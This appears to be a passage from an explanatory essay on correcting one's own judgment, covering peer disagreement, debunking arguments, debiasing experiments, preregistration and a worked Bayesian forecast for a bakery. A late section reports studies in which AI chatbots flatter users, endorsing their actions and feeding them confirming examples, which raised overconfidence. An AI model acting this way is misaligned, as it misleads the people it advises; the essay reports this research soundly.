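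Philosophers called conciliationists think people should move toward the views of those who disagree with them, if they have independent reason to think those people are about as likely to be right. Kelly replied that if two sisters add the same figures and get different totals, whoever added correctly has better grounds for her answer. That is true, but both sisters think they added correctly, so they should check the sum again before anyone relies on it.

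Philosophers have no such way to check. Christensen cites David Bourget's analysis of a 2020 survey, which found that two philosophers picked at random would probably disagree on about half of its 100 questions. Their views hardly cluster, so a philosopher can't just hope that she has joined the right one of two big schools of thought. To be confident of all her controversial opinions, she has to think that she is extremely lucky or exceptionally talented. Christensen thinks most philosophers should give up that confidence. He would even apply this to a new theory that nobody has disputed yet, because philosophers have disputed every interesting theory so far.

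People can avoid this conclusion by deciding that those who disagree with them are biased. Ballantyne (2015), in *Debunking Biased Thinkers*, calls this debunking reasoning and notes that conciliationists and their critics both accept it in some cases. If the founder's landlord wants the premises back, she has good reason to give less weight to his gloomy forecast for the bakery. But people notice bias in others much more easily than in themselves, so they are likely to overuse this defense. The founder also has a motive that could bias her, since she would like to believe the bakery won't close.

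Agreement can also be a reason to doubt a conclusion. *You can always discredit one true story by setting up ten others* discusses "unwelcome epistemic company", its term for finding that people with poor judgment share your belief. If the founder's uncle is enthusiastic about every business, successful or not, his enthusiasm for her bakery is no evidence either way. She should worry only if he tends to prefer businesses that fail, or if she discovers that she has been reasoning as he does.

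### Where a belief came from

People often try to discredit a belief by explaining why someone holds it, as when a friend tells the founder, "You only think it will survive because you own it." Plunkett, Buchak and Lombrozo describe a clear case in which this works in *When and why people think beliefs are "debunked" by scientific explanations* (2020). Suppose you believe that sunlight is extremely dangerous, then learn that you have a virus that makes people believe this. You would have believed it whether or not it was true, so you should give it up. In the formula, r is zero and you go back to b.

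Most people seem to reason this way, at least about others. In one experiment, 173 adults read about a man who learns that part of his brain was active when he thought about one of his beliefs, such as the belief that God exists. They thought he should become less confident if activity there usually accompanied false beliefs, and more confident if it usually accompanied true ones. Four further experiments suggested that when people don't know how reliable a process is, they judge it by whether it is working normally. This is a poor test for wishful thinking, because wishful thinking may be a normal part of how minds work.

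It is harder to say what people should do when they learn that their upbringing, nationality or politics shaped a belief. The philosopher Roger White has argued that the cause of a belief is a reason to doubt it only if the cause suggests that the belief is mistaken. For example, someone may accept the theory of evolution only because her town happened to have a good biology teacher, but her luck doesn't make the theory less likely to be true.

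*Irrelevant Influences* (Vavova, 2016) argues that people have to revise a belief only when they have good independent reason to think they are mistaken, not when they merely lack independent proof that they aren't. If lacking proof were enough, they would have to give up nearly all their beliefs, because nobody can show that their thinking is reliable without relying on some of that thinking.

White's and Vavova's arguments suggest an objection to much of the case for humility. Psychologists have shown that people are generally biased, but this may be weak evidence about one person's answer to one question. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Self-Doubt* describes a witness who saw a murder at close range and is sure that the killer is number three in a line-up. She then learns that eyewitnesses are generally overconfident. It seems she should have some doubt, but it's not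 obvious that the general finding should outweigh what she saw.

If an eyewitness knows nothing else about how reliable she is, the general record of eyewitnesses is the best evidence she has. More specific evidence should count for more, but only if it helps distinguish accurate witnesses from mistaken ones. If she had worked with the man she identified for ten years, studies of people identifying strangers would hardly apply to her. Feeling certain is much weaker evidence, since mistaken witnesses often feel certain too.

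The founder can use the same test. Suppose that 64 of 100 firms like hers will survive, and that 32 of those 64 have a year of signed orders, compared with 6 of the 36 that will fail. Signed orders would then raise her estimated chance of survival from 64% to 84% (32 in 38). Suppose also that the founders of 60 of the 64 survivors and 34 of the 36 failures feel that they have thought the matter through carefully. If this feeling is her only evidence, her estimated chance is still 64% (60 in 94).

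Evidence of bias can be worth acting on even when it is too weak to justify giving up a belief. Yarandi calls these "gray cases" in *On the Practical Significance of Irrelevant Factors* and argues that they give people a reason to investigate. Christensen gives the example of a teacher who has never noticed himself marking women's essays down but learns that such bias is common. He can start covering up the names without first deciding how biased he is.

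### Doubting the case for doubt

The founder could also object that the case for discounting her conclusions is itself fallible human reasoning. She might ask why, if people reason so badly, she should trust the psychologists and philosophers who say so.

It's reasonable to doubt them, and the formula can take account of this doubt. Suppose she thinks there is a 70% chance that the case for putting r at 80% is sound, and a 30% chance that her reasoning needs no discount at all. Her estimate of r should then be 86%:

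0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 1 = 0.86

With c at 95% and b at 50%, her credence comes to about 89%. Her doubts about the case for humility make the discount smaller, but she would have to be certain that the case is mistaken to remove it.

Hume had already rejected the idea that an argument against reason must defeat itself. He thought such an argument has as much authority as reason does at the time, and that the two weaken together. The founder's doubts can be much narrower. She can trust her ability to count and use it to check how many of her forecasts came true. Christensen points out that people can take clear evidence of a particular weakness seriously, as he does with his own sense of direction, without having to justify all of their thinking at once.

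Conciliationists face a harder version of this problem. Many good philosophers reject conciliationism, so conciliationists should apparently lose confidence in it. Elga suggested that conciliationism should not apply to itself. Christensen doubts this, because philosophers use the same abilities to argue about disagreement as about anything else, and are no more reliable at it.

Christensen answers that someone can lose confidence in conciliationism and still do what it recommends. He imagines a student called Modini who is 95% sure of her solution to a well-known puzzle in decision theory. She learns that a little over 70% of decision theorists share her view and that over 20% hold the main alternative, so she drops to 75%. Older students then persuade her that rational people ignore such considerations and trust their own minds. She now thinks her 75% confidence is probably irrational.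 But she has learned nothing about the puzzle or about how good she is at solving it, so she has no reason to go back to 95%.

This answer works because people can respond to evidence of their own mistakes without a theory of rationality. Someone who knows that hypoxic people often feel sure of wrong answers, and then learns that she is hypoxic, should doubt her answer even if she has never heard of conciliationism. Christensen said in an interview with 3:16 AM that he suspects he is a bit more confident in conciliationism than the view itself allows.

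### Refusing to act on persuasive arguments

The blogger Scott Alexander defends a much stronger form of self-distrust in the Slate Star Codex essay *Epistemic Learned Helplessness*, first posted in 2013. When he was young, he read a book of pseudohistory by Immanuel Velikovsky and thought it was obviously correct. He then read the rebuttals, which seemed just as obviously correct, until the replies to them changed his mind again. He stopped going back and forth after he read other cranks. Several were almost as convincing as Velikovsky, but their theories contradicted one another, so he concluded that he couldn't tell good arguments about ancient history from bad ones. He now accepts what professional archaeologists believe and ignores arguments against it, however good they sound.

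A simple calculation supports him. Suppose 10 of 1,000 fringe theories are true, and he would find the case for 90% of the true ones convincing. If he would also find the case for 90% of the false ones convincing, then being convinced is no evidence that a theory is true, and his credence in it should stay at 1%. If only 45% of the false ones would convince him, being convinced should still raise his credence to only 2%.

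Alexander thinks that most people should treat arguments outside their own field this way, since otherwise any clever politician or swindler could talk them into anything. He goes too far when he says he would refuse to admit even the slightest possibility that such a theory is right, because the calculation gives him a reason to keep his credence at 1%, not to lower it to zero.

A policy like this can also stop people from discovering that the experts are wrong. Alexander admits this, and is glad that some people never adopt the policy, because only they can find out that "something basic and unquestionable is wrong". In a later Astral Codex Ten essay, *Contra Kavanagh On Fideism*, he complains that critics of a theory about giant underwater pyramids mocked its believers without explaining the pyramids. Learning enough geology to understand how natural processes can make rocks look artificial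 helped him. This improved his judgment, so he had less need to distrust it.

The same objection applies to milder forms of deference. If everyone adopts the majority's view, nobody will be left to notice its mistakes. Levy (2023), in *Against Intellectual Autonomy*, argues that people are social animals who need social virtues, so "intellectual autonomy" is at best a misleading name for the ability to weigh others' testimony against one's own thinking. But a group also needs its members to contribute what they have worked out for themselves.

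People can share their own judgment without being overconfident if they report it separately from their final credence. For example, a founder's sister could tell her, "From the accounts alone I'd give it 40%, but you know the business better, so I'd say 60%." If the sister said only 60%, the founder might take that as independent support, even though it's partly based on the founder's own opinion.

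People can also work on an idea they think is probably wrong. If ten researchers each pursue a different unpopular theory with an independent 10% chance of being true, there is about a 65% chance that at least one is true. Each researcher can use her theory as a premise without believing it, and Christensen agrees that philosophers can advocate views they aren't confident in. The researchers may find it hard to keep their confidence at 10%, though, since the debaters moved toward their assigned side after only 15 minutes of preparing to argue for it.

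## Trials of methods for correcting one's own judgment

A founder who knows she should discount her own conclusions must still decide by how much. Reasoning well in the first place would be better, and researchers have tested several ways to help people do this. Simply telling them to be fair seems to be one of the least useful.

### Considering the opposite

Lord, Lepper and Preston (1984), in *Considering the opposite*, repeated the 1979 experiment in which supporters and opponents of the death penalty read two invented studies of it. Some students got no special instructions, and others were told to be as objective and unbiased as possible. The rest were told to ask themselves at each step whether they would have judged the study the same way if it had produced the opposite result. Students told to be objective were about as biased as those without special instructions, but those told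 to imagine the opposite result showed little or no bias.

A second experiment tested the idea on how people question strangers. To find out whether a stranger is an extravert, people tend to ask questions that would make anyone sound outgoing. As in the first experiment, asking participants to be fair had little effect, but their questions became more balanced when the materials brought to mind that the stranger might be an introvert.

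Most people who try to be objective think they already are, so telling them to be objective gives them nothing new to do. Asking them to imagine the opposite result gives them a specific comparison to make. Listing the weaknesses in their own case was a similarly specific task for the mock litigants, and it worked for them when general warnings hadn't.

The students received the instruction and gave their judgments in the same session, so the experiments don't show whether anyone kept up the habit. They also don't show that the students became more accurate. On the Bayesian account, people should trust a study somewhat more when it agrees with what they already believe, so removing that difference entirely could overcorrect. Researchers need questions with known answers to test whether a method makes people more accurate.

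### An hour of probability training

Volunteers in the Good Judgment Project forecast events that either happened or didn't, so their accuracy could be checked. In each of four yearly tournaments between 2011 and 2015, the project compared volunteers it had randomly assigned to training with others who got none. The training took no more than an hour and taught volunteers to start from how often similar events have happened, change a forecast in proportion to new evidence, average independent estimates and watch for common biases.

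Trained forecasters had better Brier scores every year, by 10%, 12%, 6% and 7%. An improvement of 10% would lower a score from 0.20 to 0.18. The advantage lasted through each nine-month tournament and carried over to questions the training hadn't covered, such as whether Russia would test a missile by a certain date. Barbara Mellers and colleagues (2014) report that training improved both calibration and the ability to tell likely events from unlikely ones. Working in teams and grouping the best forecasters together also helped. In *Forecasting Tournaments*, Tetlock, Mellers and colleagues (2014) attribute the project's victory over its rivals to these methods combined with better ways of averaging forecasts.

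It's less clear which part of the training helped. In the first year, some volunteers took a different course, on imagining best and worst cases and challenging assumptions, and their scores improved by 11%. Trained forecasters did better when they said they had compared an event with similar past events, but they chose when to do this, so they may have done it on easier questions. In the first year, training also led people to update their forecasts more often, which explained part of the benefit.

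The analysis left out anyone who answered 30 questions or fewer, so it shows how training affects people who keep forecasting. Practice alone seems to help less than training, since volunteers who returned for another year weren't significantly more accurate than newcomers, even though they had been able to see their scores.

### Games and videos about bias

Morewedge, Yoon and colleagues (2015), in *Debiasing Decisions*, tested training aimed at particular biases by randomly assigning people to play a computer game for about an hour or watch a half-hour video. In one game, players searched for a missing neighbor, made decisions that tend to bring out biases, and then got personal feedback and practice problems. The video explained the same biases and how to avoid them.

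The first experiment, with 243 people, covered the bias blind spot, confirmation bias (seeking and reading evidence in favor of what one already thinks) and the habit of explaining behavior by character when the situation explains it better. The second, with 238 people, covered relying too much on the first number one sees, assuming that others think as one does, and judging how likely something is by how typical it looks. The table gives the fall in people's bias scores since before the training:

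| Training | Immediately afterwards | 8 or 12 weeks later |
|---|---|---|
| First game | 46% | 35% |
| First video | 19% | 20% |
| Second game | 32% | 24% |
| Second video | 26% | 19% |

Players of the first game learned about three kinds of confirmation-bias problem, and two months later they were also less biased on three kinds the game hadn't covered. But everyone in the experiments received some training, so part of the improvement could have come from taking similar tests several times. That wouldn't explain why the games generally worked better than the videos.

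Right after the training, people who had watched a video were better than game players at recognizing the biases in examples, but their own answers were more biased. So recognizing a bias doesn't do much to prevent it. The fall in the bias blind spot may be only a change in how people describe themselves.

*Debiasing Training Improves Decision Making in the Field* (Sellier, Scopelliti and Morewedge, 2019) tested whether the first game helped people who didn't know their bias was being measured. Business students in Paris played it at different times over 20 days. In a class with no apparent connection to the game, they had to decide whether a racing team should compete in cold weather. The case was modelled on the decision to launch the space shuttle *Challenger*. Students had to compare two separate graphs to see that the engine would almost certainly fail.

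Of the 108 students who hadn't yet played the game, 72% chose to race, compared with 59% of the 182 who had. This is a relative fall of 19%, which matches the abstract on the publisher's site, but the abstract printed with the article gives 29%. Trained students were also less confident in their decisions. Of the 57 who had played at least six weeks earlier, 63% chose to race, but the group is so small that its difference from the untrained students could easily be due to chance.

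The students picked their own training dates, and 22 of the untrained ones had signed up but never came. More diligent students may have trained earlier, and the trained group scored slightly higher on a test of careful thinking. The effect remained when Sellier and colleagues controlled for this score and for grades, and also when they looked only at students who trained within three days before or after the case. The result is encouraging, but most of the trained students still made the wrong choice.

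### Paying people to be accurate

In a 2023 paper, *Cognitive Biases*, Enke, Gneezy and colleagues tested whether people reason badly because they don't try hard enough. They compared small bonuses with ones worth more than a month's income, using 1,236 students in Nairobi and problems such as those in which people neglect base rates. With the large bonuses, students spent longer on the problems, but their answers improved only slightly or not at all.

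Paying people for accuracy seems to work better when they already know the right answer but have a reason not to give it. Bullock, Gerber and colleagues found in 2015 that small payments for correct answers cut the gap between Republicans' and Democrats' answers to factual questions by more than half. Some of those people had presumably been using their answers to show support for their party. Zimmermann's students also remembered bad feedback better when they were paid to. Debaters, who had no such knowledge, shifted toward their assigned side despite payments for accuracy.

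Morewedge and colleagues warn that higher stakes can make a bias worse if people respond by working harder at the wrong method. A founder who has risked her savings on a bakery already has a strong incentive to forecast well, but that incentive may lead her to search harder for signs that the bakery will survive.

### Philosophers who stopped to reflect

*Philosophers' Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise and Reflection* (Schwitzgebel and Cushman, 2015) compared 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy, who had years of training in argument, with 921 academics from other fields. In one problem, a disease will kill 800 people unless the government acts. One program will save 200 of them, and the other has a one-in-four chance of saving everyone. Some participants read the same choice described in terms of how many people would die.

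The wording made a large difference to both groups. Among philosophers, 32% chose the gamble when they read about people being saved and 79% when they read about people dying. The figures for the other academics were 43% and 83%.

The order of the questions also affected the answers. Participants judged whether it is wrong to divert a runaway boxcar so that it kills one person instead of five, and whether it is wrong to stop it by pushing or dropping someone into its path. Among professors specializing in ethics, 26% rated the two acts as morally equivalent when they judged the diversion first, compared with 56% when they judged it second.

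Half of the participants had to wait 15 seconds before answering each question and were told to consider arguments on both sides and other ways of describing the case. They spent about twice as long on the boxcar problems as the other half did, but the wording and order affected their answers just as much. Participants who were familiar with the problems, claimed expertise on them or reported having had a stable opinion beforehand were no less affected. *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments*, a later guest post on Daily Nous, reports that other studies have confirmed that philosophers are susceptible to such influences.

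One defense of the philosophers is that "200 people will be saved" could mean at least 200, in which case the two descriptions aren't equivalent. Schwitzgebel and Cushman reply that experts would know the intended meaning, and that if the ambiguity explained the result, the wording should have affected both problems equally, which it didn't.

These results don't necessarily contradict the success of considering the opposite, although the philosophers were told to imagine other descriptions. The instructions were general, and a person can follow them without ever rewriting "200 saved" as "600 dead". The philosophers also had no feedback, because a moral dilemma has no agreed answer to check against, whereas the forecasters and game players could find out when they were wrong. And neither order nor wording gives people a reason to want a particular conclusion to be true, so the study provides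 little evidence about how philosophers handle arguments for views they cherish.

### Methods that don't require self-insight

All of these methods ask people to think differently. Other methods restrict what people can do after they see a result, so they can work even for someone who doesn't know she is biased.

The simplest method is to write down a prediction and date it. In 1972, Baruch Fischhoff and Ruth Beyth asked students how likely various outcomes were before President Nixon visited China and the Soviet Union. When the students later tried to remember their answers, they tended to recall giving higher probabilities than they actually had to events they believed had happened. With a dated copy of their answers, they could have seen the mistake.

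Scientists preregister a study by publishing its hypotheses and planned analysis before they collect the data. Kaplan and Irvin (2015) examined large heart-treatment trials funded by a US government institute, which began to require registration in 2000. Of the 30 trials published before then, 17 reported a significant benefit, compared with 2 of the 25 published later. Registration may not explain the whole fall, because other things changed over those years, including the standard care that new treatments had to beat. But it did stop researchers from choosing whichever outcome looked best and calling it the main one.

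In blind analysis, researchers choose their methods while the real result is hidden from them. For example, physicists may have a computer add a secret number to their measurements and remove it only after they have decided which data to exclude. Sarafoglou and colleagues (2023) randomly assigned 120 research teams to use either blind analysis or preregistration on the same data about religion and well-being. The teams using blind analysis departed from their plans less often, and the two methods took about the same time. The experiment did not measure whether teams reached the right answer.

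A founder could use blind analysis on her own accounts. Before she sees last year's monthly profits, she could decide from a list of dates and events which months to exclude as unusual. She then couldn't exclude a month because its profits were low.

### Opponents who agree on a test

Two people who disagree can protect each other from wishful thinking. In an adversarial collaboration, they agree in advance on a test and on what each side expects it to show.

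Supporters of two theories of consciousness approved a set of predictions, which researchers committed to neither theory then tested by recording brain activity in 256 people. Integrated information theory locates consciousness mainly toward the back of the brain's cortex, while global neuronal workspace theory gives a larger role to the front. In the main results, published in *Nature* in 2025, each theory failed at least one important test. The first had predicted sustained synchronized activity at the back of the brain, and the second had predicted a burst of activity at the front when an image disappeared. Neither appeared as expected, but leading supporters of both theories kept their views and disputed how much the failures mattered.

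Daniel Kahneman reported in 2010 that day-to-day happiness stops rising above an income of about $75,000, and Matthew Killingsworth reported in 2021 that it keeps rising. The two then reanalyzed Killingsworth's data together, with Barbara Mellers as referee, and published the result in 2023. Happiness leveled off at about $100,000 among roughly the unhappiest fifth of people and kept rising for everyone else. Kahneman accepted that his earlier conclusion didn't hold for most people, and Killingsworth accepted that he had missed the leveling off in his own data.

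Each of them had been partly right, which probably helped. The consciousness researchers, like the forecasters who disagreed about AI risk, had more to give up. Even when opponents don't change their minds, other people can see which predictions failed, and that may be the method's main benefit.

### Choosing whom to consult

A founder without a willing opponent can ask an adviser, and many people now ask AI chatbots. Chatbots tend to agree with their users, which researchers call sycophancy. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, found that 11 leading AI models endorsed users' actions 49% more often than people did. In their three experiments with 2,405 people, a single exchange with an agreeable chatbot made people less willing to take responsibility for a personal conflict and repair it. The comparison was with a less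 agreeable chatbot, so the experiments don't show whether people would have been better off consulting nobody.

Rathje, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence*, had 3,285 people discuss political issues such as gun control with chatbots. A control group in the first experiment talked about cats and dogs instead, according to Hedrih (2026) in *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are "better than average"*. Brief conversations with chatbots instructed to agree made people's views more extreme and more certain, while chatbots instructed to challenge people made their views less so. People thought the agreeable chatbots were unbiased and the disagreeable ones highly biased. People who choose the adviser who seems fairest may therefore choose one who agrees with them.

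Agreement can mislead even a person with no wish to be right. Batista and Griffiths (2026), in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, had 557 people try to guess a rule about sets of three numbers, starting from the example 2-4-6. The rule was that all three numbers must be even. After each guess, a chatbot showed another example. Suppose a player is 50% sure that the numbers have to go up in twos, and otherwise thinks that any even numbers will do. She then sees 8-10-12. If random examples go up in twos every time under her rule and one time in ten under the other, her credence should rise to 91%:

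(0.5 × 1) ÷ (0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.1) = 0.91

But if the chatbot chose 8-10-12 because it fit her guess, she would have seen it under either rule, so she should stay at 50%.

Only 5.9% of people using an ordinary chatbot found the rule, compared with 29.5% of those who saw random examples. Yet by the last round, confidence had risen by 5 points on a 100-point scale among users of the ordinary chatbot and fallen by 57 points among those who saw random examples. More people in the random group left without giving a final rating, which makes the confidence figures less certain. People also couldn't propose their own examples, as they could in most real conversations.

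The largest test of ordinary decisions had a more favorable result. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026), Conlon and Schwardmann gave about 1,500 people tasks such as investing money, estimating a tax bill and sharing money with a stranger. Participants said which way they were leaning, then either talked to a chatbot or went straight to their decision. Of the considerations the chatbot raised, 62% supported the participant's leaning. Even so, talking to it narrowed the gap between people leaning in opposite directions by about a fifth and made answers to factual problems somewhat more accurate. Of 249 experts asked to predict the result, 82% had expected the gap to widen.

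When the researchers instructed the chatbot to be more agreeable, 77% of the considerations it gave supported the user, and the gap was about the same as with no chatbot. The chatbot's agreement therefore did harm, but without that instruction its useful information outweighed the harm. Conlon and Schwardmann also point out that standard chatbots had no effect on political attitudes in Rathje and colleagues' experiments. People facing an unfamiliar tax problem probably have more to learn from a chatbot than people who have argued about gun control for years.

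People's confidence is a poor guide to whether the advice helped them. Confidence rose among Conlon and Schwardmann's participants, who made somewhat better decisions, but also among Batista and Griffiths's participants, most of whom had the wrong rule. Agreeable chatbots may also make people less inclined to consult anyone else. In *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) report that such chatbots changed how people approached their closest relationships. They ran five studies with 3,075 people, and one of the studies lasted three weeks.

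A founder can get more from any adviser by hiding which answer she wants. In Conlon and Schwardmann's tests, when the opening message leaned the other way, the chance that the chatbot would raise a given argument changed by 23 percentage points. A bakery founder, for example, could describe her business without giving her own view, or ask twice, once as an optimist and once as a pessimist. The experiments didn't test this advice, but it removes the cue the chatbot was responding to.

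### A worked example

Suppose the bakery's founder has the chance to sign a longer lease. On March 1, she writes this down and gives her sister a copy:

| Entry | What she writes |
|---|---|
| Conclusion | The bakery will still be open four years from today. |
| Credence | 70% |
| What would change it | Average weekday sales from September to November, above or below 40 loaves |
| Limit on stakes | No longer lease unless the credence reaches 80%, and no mortgage on the family home at any credence |

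Her 70% starts from the 64% of similar firms that survive, plus a little for her wedding orders. She also writes down what the sales figures would mean. She thinks that 20% of bakeries that are going to survive would sell fewer than 40 loaves a day in their second autumn, and that 60% of those that are going to fail would. Low sales should therefore bring her down to 44%, and higher sales should take her up to 82%:

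Below 40: (0.7 × 0.2) ÷ (0.7 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.6) = 0.44

40 or more: (0.7 × 0.8) ÷ (0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.4) = 0.82

She can check that this test is fair by averaging the two credences she might end up with, weighted by how likely she thinks each result is. She gives low sales a 32% chance and higher sales a 68% chance, and the weighted average is 70%, the same as her current credence. If she had planned to become more confident whatever happened, like the students who said that both death penalty studies had strengthened their views, the average would have been above 70%.

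In December she adds up the sales and gets 37 loaves a day. She immediately thinks of the roadwork that closed her street for most of October. She asks herself whether she would have brought it up if she had sold 45, and admits that she wouldn't have. But the roadwork did happen, so she shouldn't ignore it either. She asks her sister, who hasn't seen the sales, how much a closed street would matter. They settle on a 40% chance of low sales for a bakery that will survive and 70% for one that will fail:

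(0.7 × 0.4) ÷ (0.7 × 0.4 + 0.3 × 0.7) = 0.57

The roadwork is a good enough excuse to raise her credence from 44% to 57%, but not back to 70%. She turns down the longer lease, writes the new credence and the reason for it under the old one, and chooses which sales figures to check in the spring.
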